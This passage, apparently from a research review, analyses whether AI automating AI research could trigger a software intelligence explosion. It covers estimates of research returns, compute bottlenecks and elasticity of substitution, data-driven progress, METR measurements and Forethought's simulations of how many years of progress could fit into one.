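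Finally, Eth and Davidson lower their range for these returns to between 0.5 and 2, because the past progress they measured happened while computing power was growing. They expect values near the bottom if progress needs large experiments, and near the top if companies can get far with methods that need little computing power, such as prompting. Because the range runs from half to twice the threshold, they put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming AI can do all AI research, hardware stays fixed and people do not intervene.

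### Newer estimates of software progress

Later estimates of the rate of software progress have not narrowed the range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several and assumes, based on the growth of staff and chips, that research input triples each year. Each value of r below is the rate of software progress divided by the growth rate of research input, with both expressed as logarithms.

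| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Part of AI development measured | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the scale of leading models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole process of building a model | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole process of building a model | 2.1 |

The tenfold figure, the newest, comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). It would make r twice the threshold, while the rates for pretraining alone put r at or below it.

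Some of this spread arises because the estimates measure different things. Some cover only pretraining, which is one part of building a model, and some come from small models, which may benefit less from new methods than large ones. But the 3.5-fold and tenfold estimates both cover the whole process of building a model, so they conflict. Outsiders have little reliable information on how much compute companies used to train their leading models after 2024, so it is hard to tell how much of a new model's improvement came from software.

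A broad measure of progress needs an equally broad measure of research input. If the tenfold figure includes gains from better training data, research input should include the cost of producing that data. Companies publish almost nothing about this spending, but if it grew faster than staff and chips, the r of 2.1 in the table is too high.

### Weaknesses in the data

#### Who counts as a researcher

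Headcount is a poor measure of research input, because ideas move between fields and organisations. For example, language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, which owe much to work on computer vision. Counting only language researchers leaves out the people who developed this technique, and counting only one company's staff leaves out academics whose work the company uses. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the growth of research input and raise r.

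Estimates of r can be much higher when the measure of research is broad and slow-growing. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson compare a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year with growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees between 1970 and 2014, which gives an r of about 4. They advise readers not to rely on this result, since few programmers invent algorithms and close to half of the types of algorithm in the data barely improved.

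Erdil and colleagues describe the same problem outside computing. The economists who estimated the returns for the American economy wanted to include the falling price of light, but they could not put together a record of the relevant research because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall. In software, Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of research explained the pace of progress significantly better than assuming that research had no effect. Research obviously does have an effect, so this result suggests that the data are too sparse to measure its size.

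#### Chips grew at the same time

An estimate of r for a software intelligence explosion must separate the progress due to researchers from the progress due to their growing supply of chips. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, an online analysis, assumes that software improves three- to fourfold a year while the number of researchers doubles and their hardware quadruples. If the researchers caused all of that improvement, r would be between 1.6 and 2. If the hardware caused nearly all of it, adding AI researchers on the same chips would achieve very little.

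Ho and Whitfill weight researchers and chips by their share of spending. If staff account for a third of research input, doubling the number of researchers on fixed chips multiplies research input by only 2^0.33, or about 1.26. The r relevant to the feedback loop is then a third of the measured r. This lowers their OpenAI estimate from 0.96 to 0.32, and their estimates based on published papers also fall below 1. Eth and Davidson make the same kind of adjustment but only halve their range. Which reduction is more accurate depends on how easily more thinking can replace more experiments.

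#### Beyond the range of past experience

The formula behind r originally described an economy in which the number of researchers and productivity both grow by a few per cent a year. A software intelligence explosion could increase research input by several orders of magnitude within a few years. The formula has no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

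Ho and Whitfill add that there is very little data on how a gain in researchers' intelligence compares with a gain in their number. If intelligence matters much more, their estimates of r are too low. But AI's intelligence may have grown more slowly than its efficiency, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would lower the estimates. They also assume steady software progress, although models that reason at length before answering may have sped it up.

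Better statistics would not fix most of these problems, so Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments. Companies could give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how many improvements they find. They could also train models with old and new algorithms on the same data to see how much of past progress came from data alone. One reader of their post questioned whether such experiments are feasible and suggested studying what stops AI from automating particular research tasks, such as its poor ability to learn from few examples. That would help predict when AI can do the research, but it would not measure how much further software can then improve.

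### Can the loop sustain itself today?

Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, use existing data to check whether today's AI research loop meets their condition for sustained acceleration, which is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1.

- They set r at exactly 1, because both software efficiency and research input roughly triple each year.
- To relate software to capability, they use Epoch AI's data on existing models. A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows 2.7-fold. They assume that better software raises the score as much as the same proportional increase in compute.
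- They have almost no direct evidence of how much each ECI point adds to research, so they calculate the value that would meet the condition. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives 0.15, which is the source of their target of 15 per cent more research per point.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this target with recent history. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, because 9 per cent compounded sixteen times is roughly a fourfold increase. Gains of 15 per cent per point would have made research more than nine times as productive. The three quantities multiply to a little under 0.6, so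 they conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

#### How firm is the result?

The result depends heavily on the rate of software progress. With the estimate of tenfold progress a year, r would be 2.1 and the target would fall to about 7 per cent per point, so a gain of 9 per cent would meet it. The same gain would meet the target at any rate above about sevenfold a year.

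The fourfold gain in productivity, however, is probably too high, because it comes from staff judging their own work. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa infers from how much code Anthropic's engineers produce that coding agents plausibly make each researcher more than twice as productive. A twofold gain would mean only 4 per cent per point.

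The target also covers research as a whole. If staff account for a third of research input, a fourfold labour uplift makes research about 1.6 times as productive, or 3 per cent per point, which misses the target even with tenfold software progress. The overestimate of productivity therefore probably matters more than any underestimate of r, and the negative result seems fairly likely to hold as an average for the period since early 2025.

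An average can hide a recent rise, though. If one of the two doublings in that fourfold gain had come from the last four of the 16 points, each of those points would have made staff about 19 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI has become much more valuable in research, citing OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute running coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. But the report also implies that research input is now growing much faster than threefold a year, so unless software progress has also sped up, r is lower than they assume.

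#### A loop that accelerates and then stalls

Even a loop that met the condition might accelerate only briefly, because AI may improve some parts of development and not others. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that stage's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while and then depend on the stage people still have to improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model more efficient to run, and less in designing new architectures.

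The loop could also speed up progress mainly in the skills used in AI research. AI might then become extraordinarily good at programming and mathematics but improve much more slowly at messier work with no quick way to check an answer. The calculation can't show this difference because it represents capability as a single number.

Cunningham and other METR researchers measured the returns to AI labour directly by paying for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train faster. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain, according to interviews, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve of returns comes from a single run on one small task, so it is weak evidence about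 leading companies. But it weakens a premise of nearly every estimate of r, that doubling AI research yields as much progress as doubling human research has.

AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how much compute they have used to train each model since 2024, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. There are no public figures for what they spend on the agents.

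## Could a fixed supply of computing power stop the loop?

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 100 large experiments a week. It then replaces the researchers with a million AI systems. They have many more ideas and write the code for each one in minutes, but the chips still run only 100 large experiments a week, or fewer if the AI systems themselves take up some of the chips. Machine learning researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, so most of the AI systems would be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

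Research would still speed up at first, because the many AI researchers could plan experiments better. But later improvements are harder to find, so each one takes more experiments than the last. Once the AI systems were using the chips as well as possible, the pace would fall. Davidson, who thinks a software intelligence explosion is plausible, considers this the best objection and examines it at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

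### What extra labour can achieve on the same chips

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. A simple one, the Cobb-Douglas function, gives research labour L and experiment compute K each a weight. With equal weights,

research speed = K^0.5 × L^0.5

where both inputs start at 1. A hundredfold increase in labour on the same chips makes research ten times as fast. The speed has no upper limit, but it rises only with the square root of labour.

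The square root also makes the feedback loop harder to sustain. Earlier, r had to exceed 1 because doubling software efficiency doubled the research done each month. If doubling efficiency multiplies research by only 1.41, r has to exceed 2. In general, the threshold is 1 divided by the weight of labour, so it is 3 if that weight is one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI.

This higher threshold applies only to values of r that don't account for the compute bottleneck. Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 and Ho and Whitfill's 0.32 for OpenAI already account for it, so the right threshold for both is still 1. Comparing them with 2 or 3 would count the bottleneck twice.

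The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1. A more general formula allows any value:

research speed = [a × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here a is the weight of compute. If σ is below 1, the speed cannot exceed (1/a)^(σ/(1 − σ)), however much labour the company adds. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, the formula becomes 2/(1/K + 1/L). As labour grows without limit, 1/L falls to zero, so research goes at most twice as fast.

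The table shows how many times faster research would go with more labour on the same chips, if the two inputs have equal weights.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

These ceilings are lower than the ones Tadepalli's formula gives for tasks only people can do. When AI takes over some tasks, people can move to the remaining ones and partly relieve the shortage. But experiment chips already run only experiments, so automation doesn't free up more chips for them.

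The four rows differ by less than a factor of two at ten times the labour, so we could learn little about the ceiling from a modest speed-up today. The ceiling also depends on the weights, which Davidson treats as a minor detail. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8.

#### A loop that slows from the start

A ceiling on research speed weakens the feedback long before research reaches it. Suppose σ is 0.83 and full automation gives a company 900 times as much research labour, the figure from Forethought's definition. Research then goes ten times as fast. But doubling the labour again adds only about 14 per cent to the speed, compared with 41 per cent under the Cobb-Douglas function, and r would have to be about 5 for progress to accelerate.

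With r at 2, software that doubled every six months before automation would next double in about 20 days, and the seventh doubling would take about three months. The loop never accelerates, but if researchers don't duplicate each other's work and training runs cause no delay, software would still double seven times, a 128-fold gain, in less than eleven months. At the old pace, it would double fewer than two times in that period.

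### Evidence on the elasticity

Davidson's essay responds to an earlier argument from Epoch, which used an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, research could never go more than about six times as fast. According to Davidson, estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which limits the speed-up to somewhere between 2 and 100 times.

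Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI companies themselves, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over this period, so if compute can easily replace labour, companies should have bought a lot more of it per researcher.

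Measured this way, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, the two are good substitutes, and the threshold for r stays at 1.

Whitfill and Wu's other calculation replaces the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. As those runs grow, each such experiment needs more chips. This calculation gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing without more experiments, so an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, so that even a fixed number of human researchers would make ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

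#### Why the same data give opposite answers

Suppose compute becomes four times cheaper while pay stays the same, and a company with a constant staff buys 16 times as much compute for research. Compute per researcher has risen by the square of the price change, which implies an elasticity of 2. But if the company's largest training run also grows 16-fold, the company can run no more experiments of the largest size than before, and each costs four times as much because it uses 16 times the compute at a quarter of the price. The company has not replaced any of these experiments with labour even though they became more expensive, which implies an elasticity of zero.

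Neither calculation is clearly right. If the amount of compute were the correct measure, accounting for the size of the training runs should have left the estimate at about 2.58. It did not, which counts against the first calculation. The second depends on an especially weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This makes the number of large experiments a company could run constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

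The first estimate is also less certain than its standard error implies. It falls to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while the first estimate is above it. The difference may matter little in practice, since an elasticity of 0.89 with equal weights would put the ceiling above 300.

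Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, but they consider it unclear whether experiments have to grow this way.

### Can researchers manage with fewer chips?

Davidson expects the elasticity to lie between 0.83 and 1. He gives little weight to estimates from the wider economy because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Finally, the estimates tend to rise over longer periods, possibly because, as the economist Charles Jones has suggested, businesses need time to invent methods that make good use of a sudden influx of workers. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise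 their work in days or weeks.

These are good reasons to distrust the borrowed numbers, but most of them would also apply if the true elasticity were lower. The case for a high elasticity depends on what abundant labour could do with scarce chips.

#### Smaller experiments

Researchers could test an idea on tiny models and predict what would happen at full size. If a test that uses a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-size one, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests.

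Researchers already make such predictions, but sometimes get them wrong. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule, named after lead author Jared Kaplan, for dividing compute between a larger network and more training data. It recommended too little data for large models, partly because the researchers had derived it from small ones. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected the rule two years later. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that training at 2023 scale would have required 3.7 times as much compute under the old rule.

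This example does not show that small experiments are useless, because better experimenters could have avoided two of the causes, which were leaving out some of the network's parameters and using the same warm-up period for every training run. More capable AI researchers might make fewer such mistakes. Methods that fail, or do nothing, until the model is large are a harder problem. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time on something as small as GPT-2. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, says many software innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

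#### More from each run

Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. Davidson argues that this undermines the whole objection, because the number of experiments is no longer fixed.

More efficient algorithms let a company run more useful experiments on the same chips only if researchers can keep learning from models of the old capability. Suppose a company's chips can train 100 test models, each with 1 per cent of the compute used for its main model. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given capability, the same chips can train 200 models as capable as the old test models. But the main model has improved too, and the company can still train only 100 test models that each use 1 per cent of the main model's compute. Whitfill and Wu make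 the same point about their second calculation, in which better algorithms leave the number of large experiments unchanged.

#### Do experiments need to be large at all?

Davidson's main reply is historical. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments close to that size has fallen over the past decade. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, but it did not.

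The argument counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which nothing can replace a large experiment. It is weaker if some of the apparent progress in software came from training runs getting larger. In that case, the decline in the number of large experiments could have slowed the discovery of new methods while larger runs kept the measured trend going.

#### Better choice of experiments

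AI researchers with abundant time could think harder before running experiments, design more informative tests and stop failing runs early. Some of these gains have an obvious limit. If four-fifths of experiment compute goes to uninformative runs, avoiding them all would make research five times as efficient, but only once. Coming up with better ideas to test has no such clear limit, though nobody has measured how much it could help.

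Davidson judges that research could go at least 10 times as fast, and probably 30, based on thinking through measures like these and discussing them with AI researchers. He notes that a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running smaller experiments.

Chan and colleagues observe that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. That does not imply that making them ten times faster would help as much. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, researchers ten times slower would make progress 5.5 times slower, while researchers ten times faster would speed it up only 1.8 times. Current staffing is close to the point where the gains start to shrink because companies divide their budgets so that neither staff nor chips become far scarcer than the other.

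### Gains that depended on bigger training runs

The argument so far concerns chips used for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates these from the chips that run AI researchers and the chips that train finished models, and treats a shortage of any of the three as a possible bottleneck. The case for a training bottleneck comes mainly from Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

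Language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, according to an earlier estimate. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which techniques were responsible. They trained small models, removing or replacing one technique at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the techniques saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

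They then repeated the comparison on models of different sizes. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, replaced an older type of network called an LSTM, which reads text one step at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Its advantage grew with scale, so it became more useful as companies trained larger models.

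Gundlach and colleagues extend these curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 and account for a gain of about 3,360-fold. The change from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which counts each doubling equally. Techniques whose benefit is the same at every scale contribute only a factor of 2.6.

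#### What this implies on fixed chips

If larger training runs caused half of the apparent doublings in software progress, estimates of r that credit all of them to research are twice as high as they should be. With a fixed stock of chips, a company's training runs would stop growing, and so would the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

How large the progress appears also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use the mixture-of-experts technique, in which only part of the network works on each token. Compared with LSTMs, these models seem to become about 63 per cent more efficient each year, but compared with ordinary Transformers they always need half as much compute, so they show no improvement over time. A company could therefore report rapid software progress without having found anything new.

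A fixed supply of chips would not rule out new inventions of the same kind. A company that already has a large cluster would get the full benefit of a better-scaling architecture immediately, but it would lose the further gain from training ever larger models with it. Finding one could also take a lot of computing power, since a method that helps only at large scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test. Epoch AI's essay points out that people have not found many such inventions despite looking hard, so they are probably hard to find, though a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers might do better.

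#### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most about 29 million parameters and extrapolated the results by several orders of magnitude, so a small change in the measured slope for LSTMs would greatly change the totals. They also had much less prior research to guide their choice of settings for LSTMs than for Transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

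The study's method weakens it as evidence of a compute bottleneck. If small experiments can show how an architecture will behave at 100,000 times the scale, automated researchers could use similar experiments to find the next one without many chips. If they cannot, the 352-fold figure is unreliable. The study could still be right about Transformers, whose advantage was already visible in small models, but be a poor guide to methods whose benefits appear only in large models.

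*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, without requiring a larger model. Still, matching an old model's performance with less computation is easier than reaching a new level of performance with the same chips.

### Gains that came from better data

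If software progress made models ten times more efficient each year, as guessed in Epoch AI's essay, they would have become a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models do not look different enough to explain such a gain. Growth in scale may explain part of it, but the essay gives more weight to better training data, an argument it credits to Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

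Companies used to train on largely unprocessed web text. They now filter it heavily, generate more with other models, and pay specialist firms to produce the rest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of data and model design on a small scale by combining model designs from GPT-2 to the 2025 model OLMo-2 with datasets from the same period. Changing the dataset mattered more, but they call it naive to conclude that work on models was much less important. A small test would also miss most of the benefit of any design that improves with scale.

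Better data might help sustain the loop on fixed chips, because data quality may depend less on the size of the training run and AI researchers could write and check huge numbers of training tasks. Epoch AI's essay raises the possibility of a software intelligence explosion driven only by better environments for reinforcement learning. But generating data with a model uses chips, and some methods help developers who are behind more than those in the lead.

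Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, gives a leading company a version of its existing model that needs less compute to run, so it can run more AI researchers on the same chips. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute, but the teacher had to be trained first. Distillation does not by itself produce a more capable model.

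Data could also become a bottleneck. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, and finds that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Chan and colleagues are less certain because the constraint varies between fields and may be tighter in biology, for example, than in AI research.

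Epoch AI's essay leans towards the view that compute will be a strong bottleneck and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15 per cent. Davidson finds the bottleneck argument unconvincing, but estimated a 10 to 40 per cent chance of the same gain without new hardware, a range that includes Epoch's figure.

### Research work that does not wait for chips

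The formulas above treat research labour as a single input. But when chips are scarce, extra labour can be nearly useless for some kinds of work and still valuable for others.

Writing code for experiments is the clearest example of labour whose value is limited by the supply of chips. If a company already has more experiments ready than it can run, an extra million programmers would add little. Better research taste would still help, because the company would learn more from each experiment. The AI Futures Project therefore models coding and research taste separately.

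A simple version of this separation is

research speed = research taste × output of coding labour and experiment compute

The second part can reach a ceiling while the first keeps rising. Suppose coding labour is so abundant that more of it doesn't help, and each doubling of software efficiency makes research taste 1.5 times as good. Each doubling then makes research on the same chips 1.5 times as fast, and progress accelerates if r is above about 1.7. If each doubling improves taste by only 10 per cent, r has to be above 7.

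Better research taste is a more convincing answer to the computing bottleneck than more researchers, but it depends on how quickly taste improves as software becomes more efficient, which nobody has measured well. The AI Futures Project's small surveys compare ordinary researchers with excellent ones, so they provide little evidence about that rate.

Other work needs few chips because its results are quick to check. An engineer can rewrite the code that runs a model and see within minutes whether it is faster. Improving the tools and instructions around an existing model also requires no new training run. Davidson argues that a company needs only one such route to succeed, so it would shift its effort to whichever route chips constrain least. But a route can stop producing gains, as Ord expects will happen with improvements to the tools around an unchanged model.

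### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate the elasticity directly. Ho and Whitfill's proposed trial with random compute budgets would also estimate it. A company could also vary the number of AI agents each researcher can use.

The budgets would have to differ widely. With equal weights on labour and compute, researchers given four times as many AI helpers on the same chips should progress twice as fast if σ is 1 and 1.9 times as fast if it is 0.83. An ordinary trial could not detect that difference, although σ = 0.83 implies a ceiling on progress and σ = 1 does not. Large cuts in compute would be more informative than large increases, and cheaper. If some researchers had only a hundredth of their usual compute, they should produce about 10 per cent of their usual output at σ = 1, 6 per cent at 0.83 and 2 per cent at 0.5.

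A short trial might understate how well labour can replace compute. Researchers who suddenly lose most of their chips will at first use methods designed for plentiful compute. If Jones's hypothesis applies to AI research, developing better methods would take time, though automated researchers might do it much sooner than people.

To test whether small experiments predict large ones, researchers could record their predictions from small runs before training the full-size model, then compare them with the result. Ho and Whitfill want similar tests of how well algorithms that work in small runs carry over to larger ones. Epoch AI's essay calls for repeating Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with much more compute. Tests at the largest scale need as many chips as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them.

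Companies could provide some evidence without new experiments. If they published a breakdown of their research spending, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate could use actual yearly figures for experiment compute instead of one ratio from a press report. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report how much compute limits their progress, since much of the relevant evidence exists only inside those companies.

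## How fast would it go, and how far?

Until companies publish such evidence, anyone forecasting the speed of a software intelligence explosion has to estimate the missing values and check how much the forecast depends on them. The most detailed attempts are Forethought's model, which Davidson and Houlden published in August 2025, and a model that the AI Futures Project released that December. Forethought's model starts when AI takes over all the research at a company and calculates how much progress follows. The AI Futures Project's model starts with today's AI and calculates the time between successive milestones.

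### Forethought's four estimates

Davidson and Houlden keep the supply of chips fixed and follow software from one doubling to the next. If one doubling takes D days, the next takes

D × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)) days

As before, r is the returns to software research, and each doubling of software takes less time than the last if r is above 1. The parameter p measures how well researchers work in parallel. Instantly doubling their number makes progress 2^p times as fast. The start of the curve depends on how much faster software improves once AI does all the research, and the end depends on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches those limits.

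| Parameter | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Small surveys and a simple economic formula |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Progress in computer vision, with adjustments |
| Distance to the limits, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning |
| Gain from parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Judgement |

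They draw a value for each parameter at random from its range, calculate the resulting curve, and repeat this many times.

#### The initial speed-up

Five AI researchers estimated, on average, that AI would advance five times as fast if 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced each human researcher. Software accounts for about half of AI progress, so this means that software alone would improve ten times as fast. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up in software.

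A simple formula gives a figure in between, about 15. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate some work and share the same chips. If they also think 30 times as fast, progress speeds up by another factor of 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI would have found many of the easy improvements before full automation. That correction is sensible, but nobody has measured how large it should be.

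#### Returns to research

The estimate of r starts from computer vision, as in Eth and Davidson's earlier paper, and then goes through a longer chain of adjustments.

1. Computer vision gives a starting value of 1.4.
2. More efficient training also allows smarter models, which Davidson and Houlden value at twice the gain from running more copies. This raises r to 2.8.
3. Improvements made after the main training run raise it to about 4.
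4. The supply of chips for experiments stops growing, which lowers it to about 3.
5. Researchers no longer get new and larger clusters on which nobody has yet tried the easy ideas. OpenAI's measure of progress in image recognition, which leaves out this kind of gain, showed efficiency doubling every 16 months, compared with 9 months in Epoch's. Multiplying by 9/16 gives 1.7.
6. Returns should worsen further before full automation arrives, which lowers r to 1.2.

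The adjustments almost cancel out, so the final estimate of r is close to the initial one. But each adjustment is a judgement, and if any one of the multipliers had been a fifth smaller, r would have been about 0.95, just below the threshold for acceleration. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range from a third of their estimate to three times it, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates.

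The parameter p affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens. Its median of 0.3 is the product of 0.6 for duplicated work and 0.5 for labour's share of research input. At that value, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress only 1.23 times as fast.

#### The limits of software

Davidson and Houlden extend Eth and Davidson's comparison of AI training with human learning. They assume that the first AI able to do all AI research will need 10²⁸ operations to train, 10,000 times their estimate for a human lifetime. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient, with a range of 100 to 1 million.

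They then list ways in which software could learn more efficiently than a person does.

| Source of further improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more learning data for a brain-sized system | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all learning time on the relevant job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
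| Combining the best traits found in different people | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct sharing of internal states between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The largest item comes from the Chinchilla rule, under which a model should be trained on about 20 tokens of data for each of its adjustable numbers. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ moments of experience in 30 years. By this standard it has far too little data for its size, though nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains.

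Multiplied together, the gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning brings the total to between 6 and 16. They count each order of magnitude as a year of progress because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. The median of 11 equals nearly four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

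Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this is the least secure of the four estimates. Epoch found that training a model to match GPT-2 became 100 times more efficient in three years, and Davidson and Houlden don't know of a much larger gain over any period. They also assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years.

### Years of progress in one year

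In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, more than three years of AI progress happen within one year in 57 per cent of cases, and more than ten years in 18 per cent. Three years of progress happen within four months in 41 per cent of cases, and ten years in 12 per cent.

"Three years of progress" means three years at the recent pace, when both software and computing power were growing. GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT model were about three years apart, but an explosion would start from AI that already matched human experts at AI research. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a million-fold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress, might take a company from 30,000 expert-level AI systems thinking 30 times as fast as a person to 30 million much more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast.

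The results for a whole year depend mostly on the initial speed-up. With chips fixed, software has to improve six times as fast as before to fit three years of overall progress into one, and 20 times as fast to fit in ten. Davidson and Houlden assume the initial speed-up is equally likely to fall in each doubling between 2 and 32, so about 60 per cent of their draws are above 6 and 17 per cent are above 20. These shares nearly match the simulated results, which suggests that over a year the cases in which the loop accelerates roughly offset those in which it fades. The small surveys used to estimate the initial speed-up are therefore the first thing to check in the headline figures.

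The feedback has more effect over shorter periods. Three years of progress in four months would require software to improve 18 times as fast, and only about a fifth of the draws start at least that fast. The simulations fit three years of progress into four months twice as often, because some runs accelerate into a short burst after a slower start.

In the median case (r = 1.2, p = 0.3), the feedback loop barely accelerates progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured by its value for research, has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. Each doubling is then only about 3 per cent shorter than the last. After about five months, software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, r falls below 1, and progress gradually slows. Most of the gain comes from the initial speed-up, and very little from AI improving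 AI afterwards.

The formula sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, which leaves out any ceiling on the speed of research and may make the estimates too high. Holding the supply of chips fixed lowers them, since that supply would probably keep growing.

The model also assumes that progress follows smooth trends. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress could easily average more than three times its recent pace over a year, and might exceed ten times, but would not reach 30 times "absent a major paradigm shift". By a rough calculation, they give about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than the median in AI 2027's takeoff forecast.

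### How much retraining slows the loop

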